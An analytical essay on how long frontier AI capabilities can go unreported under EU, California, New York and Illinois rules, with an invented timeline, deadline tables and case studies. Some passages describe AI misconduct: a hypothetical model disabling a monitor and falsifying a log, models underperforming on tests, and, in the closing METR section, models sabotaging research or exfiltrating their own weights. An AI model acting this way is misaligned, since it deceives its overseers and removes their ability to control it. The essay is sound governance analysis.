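# The delay between a new AI capability and the legal duties meant to govern it

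## Where delay enters between a new capability and a legal duty

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a few companies build them. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws about the severe harms these models might cause, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack that no person directs. Companies' duties under these laws include publishing their safety methods, assessing their models and reporting accidents. Each duty starts to apply when a particular event or finding, called a legal trigger, occurs, rather than when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. The lag is the time from when a system first has a capability to when someone carries out the duty meant to govern it. Models keep improving during the lag, so the model a regulator eventually reads about may no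 longer be the strongest one inside the company.

### Five kinds of trigger

The most common trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a company uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10^26. Lawmakers like compute because companies can count it and because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the research institute LawAI, calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Training compute has also become a weaker proxy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes the growing importance of the computing power spent when a model runs, which can improve its answers without new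 training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute rules and found that none attaches a duty to this kind of computing.

Release is the trigger that resembles ordinary product law. A California developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it makes the model available to outsiders, and the developer chooses that release date.

Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal systems that can write to the company's own code and start training runs, often with fewer safeguards than the version customers get. Large California developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.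 They must also describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines that word. In Europe, it is open to argument whether internal use triggers the duties for general-purpose models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) traces the distinction in EU law between release ("placing on the market") and a company's own use ("putting into service"). The duties start with release, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a model built into a working internal system should also count as placed on the market.

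A capability finding is a test result that crosses a threshold. In California, developers set their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must publish these thresholds and describe the protections they will apply when test results warrant them.

The fifth trigger is an incident, and most of the legal definitions require harm that has already happened. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten incidents through a set of escalation criteria and compared those criteria with the EU and California rules. They found one clause that applies without confirmed harm, a California provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Public health law is stricter, since the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

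Capability thresholds came into AI policy from the companies. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, dates the first major discussion of them to late 2023. Companies made "if-then" commitments that if a model had capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that they would delay deployment or development if necessary. By December 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write something similar. The early thresholds were loosely worded. One of Google's covered a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", which leaves a tester to decide what "significantly" means. Karnofsky argues that research good enough to support precise thresholds would have taken years, and that vagueness did little damage while models were failing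 even the easy tests. Vagueness does more damage once models pass those tests. Policymakers were also trying to define thresholds by capability. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 described the models it covered partly by the dangerous tasks they could perform, but used a threshold of 10^26 training operations until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later replaced that test with a minimum cost of $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill. A year later, SB 53 legally required the kind of frameworks that companies had been writing voluntarily.

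### The stages of the lag

Writers on regulation have split this kind of delay into parts before. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns robots, separates the time it takes to observe a change from the time institutions take to respond, and proposes measuring both. For frontier models five moments matter:

- t₀: the model has the capability.
- t₁: someone tests for it and gets a positive result.
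- t₂: someone decides that the result meets the legal definition.
- t₃: the company sends a report.
- t₄: an authority or the company acts.

The lag is then the sum of four intervals:

L = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃)

The developer almost entirely controls the interval between a new capability and a positive test, because it has the model and decides when to test and how much effort to put into elicitation (getting the model to show the most it can do). Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for the resulting problem, in which developers see nearly all the early signs of a hazard and have the least reason to report them. Incidents involve a similar delay, because somebody has to notice them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated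 monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

In most cases the developer also decides whether a result meets the definition, which takes judgment. In *A Moving Target*, a 2025 essay sceptical of conditional laws, Leicht argues that any such condition will be either too vague for anyone to be sure when it applies or specific enough for a developer to game, for instance by having a model underperform on the test. Leicht may overstate the dilemma, since a regulator could keep some tests secret, but vagueness and gaming both lengthen this interval or stop the process altogether.

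Only the next interval, from decision to report, regularly has a legal limit. A reporting window of W days, the time a law allows between learning of an event and reporting it, guarantees that t₃ − t₂ ≤ W but doesn't limit any earlier delay. Even this limit depends on when a company starts counting. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and SB 53 doesn't define that word. A cautious company would count from the first suspicious log entry (t₁), while another might count from the day its lawyers reached a conclusion (t₂). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found many provisions elsewhere that set no number of days and require a report only "promptly" or "without undue delay".

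After a report is filed, the delay depends on how quickly the authority acts, or on how quickly the company's engineers work if the duty is to add safeguards. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports but sets no deadline. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the consequences of a report as unclear.

### One model, every deadline met

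In this invented example, a company is subject to a law with four rules modelled on California's. It must publish a risk report when it releases a model, send the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and follow its own published safety framework. The framework has a threshold for models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The company has promised to restrict staff access to models above that threshold and tighten monitoring.

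On 4 January 2027 the company assesses the model and finds it below the threshold. Training continues, and by 11 January the model has the ability, though nobody knows it. On 1 February engineers start using the model on the company's code, relying on the January assessment. They fine-tune it through February and March and connect it to new tools, but under the company's criteria each change is too small to require a new assessment. (Kwon and Casper describe this kind of drift between a January assessment and March.) On 31 March the company sends out its quarterly summary, which accurately reports the 4 January result.

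In April a team tests the model with better tools before its release, and on 30 April the team sees it break into test systems unaided. A committee asks for repeat runs and concludes on 20 May that the model is over the threshold. Engineers start on the promised restrictions the same day. The next summary reaches the state on schedule on 30 June, and the restrictions take effect on 4 August.

| Interval | Dates in 2027 | Days | Who set the pace | Legal limit |
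| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to positive test | 11 January to 30 April | 109 | Company testers | None |
| Positive test to decision | 30 April to 20 May | 20 | Company committee | None |
| Decision to report | 20 May to 30 June | 41 | Company, on a quarterly schedule | About three months |
| Report to safeguards | 30 June to 4 August | 35 | Company engineers | None |

The lag is 205 days, although the company has missed no deadline. If it releases the model on 1 September and publishes its risk report the same day, the public learns of the ability after 233 days. A shorter reporting window would have changed little. Even if the company had written to the state on 21 May, the restrictions would still have arrived on 4 August unless an official had pressed for them sooner. The company would also have complied if the team had put off both its tests and the release until the autumn.

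The 15-day incident rule counts from discovery, so the state can learn of an incident long after it happens. Suppose that on 22 February the model switches off a monitoring program and falsifies a log to hide this, in a way serious enough to fall under California's deception clause. A reviewer finds the log on 5 May, and the company reports on 20 May, the fifteenth day. The state learns of the event 87 days after it happened, including 72 days before the clock started.

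### Advance and after-the-fact triggers

An after-the-fact trigger starts a duty only once someone has measured a capability or a harm has occurred. An advance trigger uses something that precedes the capability, such as planned computing power or a forecast. The two differ in what *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group to guide the state's legislation, calls "determination time", the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate training compute before training, for its own budget, but it gets test results only after development and can observe effects on the public only after deployment. The working group concludes that a law can hardly require precautions at a stage before anyone can tell whether the law applies.

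The EU already has an advance trigger of this kind. The European Commission's *Article 52*, its online text of that part of the AI Act, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk condition or of when "it becomes known that it will be met". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the explanatory text, attributes this to the considerable planning that training takes, including allocating computing power in advance. If the invented company had booked its chips on 1 September 2026, its notice would have been due by 15 September, 118 days before the model had the ability. But the notice would have concerned the size of a training run, so nobody reading it could have learned that the model would be able to break into computers.

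Leicht sees problems with both acting early and waiting. Because the same chips serve many purposes, Leicht argues, nobody could have foreseen the shift to models that reason at length before answering by watching where computing power went. Waiting is also risky, since a sudden jump in capability could do its damage before the effects show up in any statistics. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* proposes using compute as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

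Release and internal use don't fit neatly into either category. They require no measurement or harm, but they normally happen after the capability exists, so a duty tied to them starts after the lag has begun. A compute threshold is an advance trigger only if it is based on the compute a developer plans to use. If it is based on the final count, the duty takes effect late in training, when the model may already have the capability.

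Whether a lag of some months matters depends on how much changes in the meantime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the condition as τ_capability < τ_response, meaning that consequential changes to a system arrive faster than anyone can assess them and respond. As the paper notes, the inequality does not prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may cover a change and a company can hold a system back until it is ready.

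Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the lag. Legal texts give the length of the reporting window and the event that opens it, but not how long companies take before that event. Companies' records of internal use and outside testers' records can supply some of the earlier dates, at least where companies publish them. The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, offers one real sequence to compare with the invented one, though a single case cannot establish a typical length. Experiments in which researchers retest a model with better elicitation bear on the interval between t₀ and t₁, since they can show that an earlier test missed an ability the model already had. Measurements of doubling time, the time a chosen measure of capability takes to double, convert a delay in days into an amount of progress. Theoretical models of a fast takeoff, in which AI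 improves AI so quickly that years of progress fit into months or less, are the most speculative evidence, but they are also the only evidence on whether any after-the-fact trigger could work at that pace.

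## What the laws say about when duties start and how fast reports are due

Four statutes set most of the deadlines for frontier models, and as of December 2026 only two, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, are in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in what *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) identifies as its final version. The Illinois law takes effect in stages, with company registration and whistleblower rules starting on 1 January 2027 and the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor starting on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so developers have almost 18 months from the signing before Illinois requires a framework.

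### Which companies the laws cover, and from when

All three state laws apply to a "frontier developer" and set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has begun training a model and intends to use that much computing power, and New York's definition matches it. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a large training run. But the duty to report incidents concerns frontier models, and California defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the law does not require the company to report an accident that happens after only 6 × 10^25 operations, though a court might well read the duty more broadly.

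The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework and sending summaries of internal-use risk, apply only to a "large" developer, meaning one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. If a company's annual revenue first passes that threshold in 2027, it becomes large on 1 January 2028, regardless of what its models can do before then. The biggest companies passed the threshold long ago, so the rule matters more for a well-funded laboratory that sells little or nothing. California's legislators wrote into the law that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

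New York and Illinois add a registration duty. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar rule. This duty can apply before a model exists, so it is the earliest in any of the state laws. But the statement mainly gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials don't learn from it what the company is building.

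### Incident deadlines

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, and in most cases an incident qualifies only if it involves death, injury or other harm. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". In the invented case above, a model falsified a log on 22 February and a reviewer found the log on 5 May. If the 15 days ran from the incident, the report would have been due on 9 March, eight weeks before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. The company could not have met that deadline, though such a rule would at least penalize weak monitoring. Under the enacted rule, the 15 days start on 5 May, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets a later deadline.

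New York's Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Act has no rule for choosing between the two. The sensible reading is whichever comes first, because a company that could wait for its own determination would never need to consider the second starting point. Illinois avoids the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

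The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists both the reasonable-belief standard and the shorter reporting window as differences from California's law. The standard may matter more than the number of hours. Suppose the company's lawyers study the falsified log for 20 days, conclude on 25 May that it meets the definition, and treat that conclusion as the discovery. The report to California would be due on 9 June. The report to New York or Illinois would be due by 8 May, assuming the log itself was enough to support a reasonable belief. If the company instead counts from 5 May in every state, the shorter window would bring the report only 12 days sooner, 75 days after the event instead of 87.

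All three states shorten the period to 24 hours when a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be the office that handles ordinary incident reports. This rule applies only once an incident has occurred. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not require a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. However, an employee responsible for managing such risks can report that danger to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority before any incident occurs, with legal protection against retaliation.

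In Europe the incident deadlines come from the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a document that companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. A company that declines to sign, as Meta has, must show by other means that it complies. The Code counts from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the time allowed depends on the harm:

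- serious disruption to critical infrastructure: 2 days
- a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model): 5 days
- a person's death: 10 days
- serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment: 15 days

The order probably reflects how fast each kind of harm can spread, since a death gets a longer deadline than a power failure. The Code also requires the company to send an intermediate report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it. If an investigation runs for months, officials could get much more information under the European rule than under the state laws, even where the first report arrives later.

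### Duties tied to training, release and change

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one. A provider's two weeks to notify the Commission can start before a model reaches the threshold, once the provider knows that it will. What counts as knowing is less clear. A company that has reserved the chips for a run far above the threshold can hardly deny knowing, but a company planning a run close to the threshold might argue that plans change and that it knew only in the last weeks of training. According to Kodama and Chen, the safety requirements bind any company with a model above the threshold deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver.

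Developers don't have to report most of the detail about a model until they release it. Kwon and Casper explain that the Code requires a detailed Model Report when a company places a model on the market, while the main document for a system kept in-house is a high-level safety framework. How far the Act applies to unreleased models is disputed. The state laws also require a public transparency report at release, in which a large developer must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A substantially modified version of an old model needs a report too, and a large developer sets the criteria for what counts as substantial in its own framework.

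Measure 7.6 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a company to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Kwon and Casper write that a company must also reassess a model with systemic risk when its capabilities change materially, and that the company decides what is material. The state laws have no such six-month rule. They require a large developer to review its framework once a year, but the framework is a document about procedures, and a company can review it without running any tests.

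The Code recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release, as Kodama and Chen note. It also expects companies to bring in independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The state laws set no minimum testing time, so a Californian company could test for two days, publish an accurate summary of its results and meet the release deadline.

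### Federal arrangements in the United States

Congress has not passed any of the pending bills on frontier AI, so federal practice rests on an executive order, export controls and voluntary promises. The order, which President Trump issued in June, calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company that offered access for a week would still be within the limit.

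The period counts backwards from release, so it also depends on a date the company picks. In the invented example, the company releases its model on 1 September, so the government could first see it on 2 August. By then the model has had the dangerous ability for 203 days, and the company's own restrictions take effect two days later.

The government has also shown that it can act without any such timetable. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis concludes that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. Because the government can use this power without waiting for a safety report, it could greatly shorten the last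 interval of the lag. But companies cannot plan for its use as they would for a deadline, and outsiders cannot easily judge it. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials were withholding details of how the framework works.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the president. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported the accord's deadlines in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. No test result or incident would bring those dates forward.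 *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies as a step toward self-regulation, but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

Federal rules could also displace the state deadlines. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California may also accept compliance with a federal incident rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California. New York has the same option but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

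| Law or arrangement | Starting event | When the clock begins | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Illinois Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
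| All three states | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours |
| All three states | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Release | Report due by release |
| All three states | Assessment of risk from internal use | Calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations | Threshold met, or known that it will be | Two weeks |
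| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market | Release | Model Report due at release |
| EU Code of Practice | Keeping one of the company's most capable models on the market | Calendar | Updated Model Report at least every six months, with exceptions |
| US executive order (voluntary) | Planned release | Counted back from release | Access up to 30 days before |
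| White House accord (voluntary) | None | Calendar | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

### Knowledge, release and the calendar

Every incident deadline in the table starts from what the developer knows. This is fair, because a developer cannot report an incident nobody has noticed, but it weakens the incentive to look. A company that reviews its logs twice a year will owe some reports much later than one that reviews them every week, and will never owe others. The reasonable-belief standard stops a company from treating an incident as undiscovered until a committee has met, but it helps only once someone has the suspicious facts.

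A developer controls a deadline more directly when release triggers it. It can use a model internally for as long as it likes without owing a transparency report, until an outsider gets access. Developers usually have a commercial reason to release, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers, but that reason is weaker when the model's most valuable use is speeding up the company's own research.

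Calendar deadlines are harder to put off, but they stay the same whatever happens. The quarterly summary is due on the same day whether nothing notable happened or a model crossed three thresholds in the first week of the quarter. The accord's dates and the Illinois audits work the same way.

### The longest lawful silence

SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months. The law sets no interval between the assessments themselves, so the quarterly rule doesn't guarantee that the state will hear about a dangerous internal model within three months.

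Let q be the time between summaries and a the time between assessments. In the worst case the model gains an ability just after one assessment and waits a for the next. If that assessment takes place just after a summary has gone out, its result waits a further q. The longest silence S is therefore:

S = a + q

Suppose a company assesses its model every three months and also sends the state a summary every three months. It sends a summary on 1 July 2027 and assesses the model on 2 July, finding nothing. The model gains the ability on 3 July. On 1 October the company sends its next summary, which truthfully describes the July assessment. On 2 October it assesses the model again and finds the ability. It tells the state on 1 January 2028, 182 days after the model gained the ability and 91 days after the company found it.

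A company could easily shorten this silence to about three months by assessing its model just before each summary, though the statute doesn't require that order. It could also lengthen the silence, because California lets the developer specify "another reasonable schedule". A company that reported every six months but still assessed every three could stay silent for about nine months, if its schedule counts as reasonable. In New York, the regulator has to agree to any schedule other than the quarterly one. The Illinois Act also mentions agreement by the state's emergency management agency, but that wording might apply only to later updates of the schedule.

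If the company makes no new assessment, neither a nor S has an upper limit. The main restraint is what the company has promised about internal use in its own framework. SB 53 makes the framework binding, so the state can enforce a promise to test every month, but it has little to enforce if the promise is vaguer.

Other rules can require disclosure sooner. Releasing the model would require a transparency report, and a critical safety incident would start the 15-day reporting period. A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that knew of the October result could not assure the public in November that its models were harmless, though it could decline to comment.

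### What the texts leave to practice

A statutory deadline sets only the latest date on which a company can lawfully report. Companies may report much sooner, perhaps because they want the regulator's trust, or they may miss the deadline without anyone finding out. The annual reports required under the statutes will eventually provide some evidence on this, though slowly. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* entry in the state's register of agency reports. New York's first is due a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. An incident reported to Illinois in January 2027 might therefore not appear in a published count for almost two years.

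Those reports will contain only anonymized and aggregated information about incidents, and all three states exempt the underlying incident reports from their public-records laws. California's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Officials can use the date to work out how long after an incident they heard of it, but not whether the company met its 15-day deadline, because the form does not have to ask when the company discovered the incident. The Office of Emergency Services could make the deadline much easier to enforce by adding a line for the discovery date.

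Internal-use summaries are even harder to check. Kwon and Casper note that the states receive them without the underlying test data and can't independently verify them. Illinois will partly address this starting in 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers compliance with the section of the Act on the framework, release reports and quarterly summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the Act doesn't require the auditor to check whether the company met the 72-hour deadline.

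The penalties are modest. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Both states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large developers. Losing customers and political trust after being caught hiding an incident might hurt a company far more than the fine, and may be the stronger reason to comply.

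Supporters of these laws present them as a starting point rather than a complete defence. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that required transparency is the right way to begin because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. They list choices California still has to make, including how officials should sort incoming information about incidents, and say the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious ones.

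That defence is reasonable if the evidence arrives in time for someone to use it. Some ways of turning evidence into new rules are slow. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions once a year, starting by 1 January 2027, and these take effect only if the legislature passes them. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by regulation, which should be quicker. Both processes depend on what companies have already reported, and under the quarterly rule those reports may not cover the newest internal model.

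## The record of internal use before release and outside testing

A quarterly summary can miss a model's whole period of internal use if that period lasts only a few weeks. If the period is longer, the summary may describe a version that staff have since changed. Companies seldom publish the dates that would show how long internal use usually lasts, so the evidence comes from a few models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

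The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried by early signs of unusual ability during training, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The first early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic announced the model and gave access to a small group of organizations that maintain important software, for security work only.

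*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the internal period at "at least six weeks". Six weeks is a minimum because it counts from 24 February, when wide use began, and the staff who trained and reviewed the model had it before then. The model could have gained its hacking ability (t₀) even earlier.

Outside groups, including government organizations, also tested the model for risks involving cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment. Anthropic's summary of the testing gives no dates, so it's unclear whether the outside groups started in February, alongside the staff, or in the last week of March.

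Outside testers may also not have tested the version that employees first used. Except where its card notes otherwise, Anthropic ran the card's evaluations on the final snapshot of the model, while employees had started with an early one. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, relays Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. A tester who saw only the final snapshot could have missed most of the worst behaviour.

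SB 53 was in force throughout the 42 days, but the whole period could have fallen between two quarterly summaries to the state. The law required a public report only when the partners got access. Anthropic chose how long to review the model before wide internal use. It also chose to hold the model back from general release, and notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it publishes, did not require this.

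Anthropic also had to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which it defines as compressing two years of progress into one. It concluded that the model had not, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Outsiders have little except the company's own documents to check such a judgement against, and those can contain mistakes. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication to explain that its red-teaming (testing by people who try to defeat a safeguard) had covered only one key component of its monitoring system.

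### Other models with known dates

OpenAI used and safety-tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in August 2025. Delaney and colleagues take these figures as a sign that internal periods have shortened. They may be right, but the three weeks cover only METR's access, and they acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer.

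| Model | What the record measures | Known length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Internal use and safety testing before release | About six months |
| GPT-5 | METR's access before release | Three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use before announcement | Six weeks |

Three weeks contain 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for evaluators.

Some outside reviews look at a company's internal risk reports instead of a single release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, published on 8 May 2026. The most capable model in the risk report was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, internally that same month, so its staff had been using it for over ten weeks when METR's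 review came out.

In April Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as very low. Later in the year, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from such models as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

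Companies chose to publish nearly all of these dates, usually in a document that accompanied a release, so the sample is probably biased. A company that has just held an unusual safety review has a reason to mention it, while a model used only internally may never get a system card. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Apollo Research published in April 2025, acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies use their systems internally. Six weeks is therefore a poor estimate of the typical figure, and nobody outside the companies knows the longest.

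### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Mythos Preview also proved good at breaking codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes using the model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The announcement came 154 days after staff first had wide access to the model, though the research must have taken some of that time.

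Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a later and more serious discovery in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. Researchers at each company had been testing unreleased models "in recent months" and had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that keep internet traffic secure. The newer post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics, so the discovery does not affect them. The companies described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public.

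The public learned of this gradually. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The Financial Times reported the next day that the companies' models had led to the warning, and the joint statement confirmed this two days later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

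The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government. On the public facts, no AI law then in force appears to have required them to. The incident rules did not apply, because a flaw found during a planned test involves neither actual harm nor a model deceiving its developer, and no release report was due for unreleased models. A quarterly summary might have mentioned the ability, possibly months later, if a company had counted it as a catastrophic risk from internal use.

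Federal policy is harder to check. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that it is unclear which models the administration's unpublished, voluntary framework covers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton appealed to the companies' promises in the White House Accord when he commented on the discoveries.

Voluntary reporting seems to have worked here, as far as outsiders can tell. But the companies had unusually good reasons to report. They rely on the same cryptography and have moved up their own switch to post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. Each also had to consider that someone else might find the weaknesses, which did happen. A company whose model had become very good at AI research would have much less reason to tell anyone, since the news would mostly help its competitors.

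The lag in this case can't be calculated because the companies are withholding their exact discovery dates. The NSA's warning came 92 days after the first weakness was found if a researcher found it on 1 September, or 31 days after if the date was 1 November. When the companies spoke publicly, they were still strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks.

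### METR's argument about harm before release

In January 2025, more than a year before Mythos Preview, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explained why testing a model just before release is not enough. Crash tests and clinical trials make sense because cars and drugs cause harm mainly when customers use them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. METR describes three ways this could happen.

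Someone could steal a model before it is tested, and later testing would not prevent the theft. Anyone who copies the model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A company can shut off public access or stop its own staff from using a model, but someone could still steal the weights as long as they exist.

Employees could also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. Many companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse dangerous requests, so an insider may have access to a more dangerous model than any customer will. METR also objects on political grounds, since a few people could be deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful tool.

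The last possibility is that the model itself acts on goals nobody intended. A model with access to a company's code might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. Delaney and colleagues explain that such sabotage could compound, because a model that helps produce training data or grade other models could corrupt the next generation. The damage might be hard to detect.

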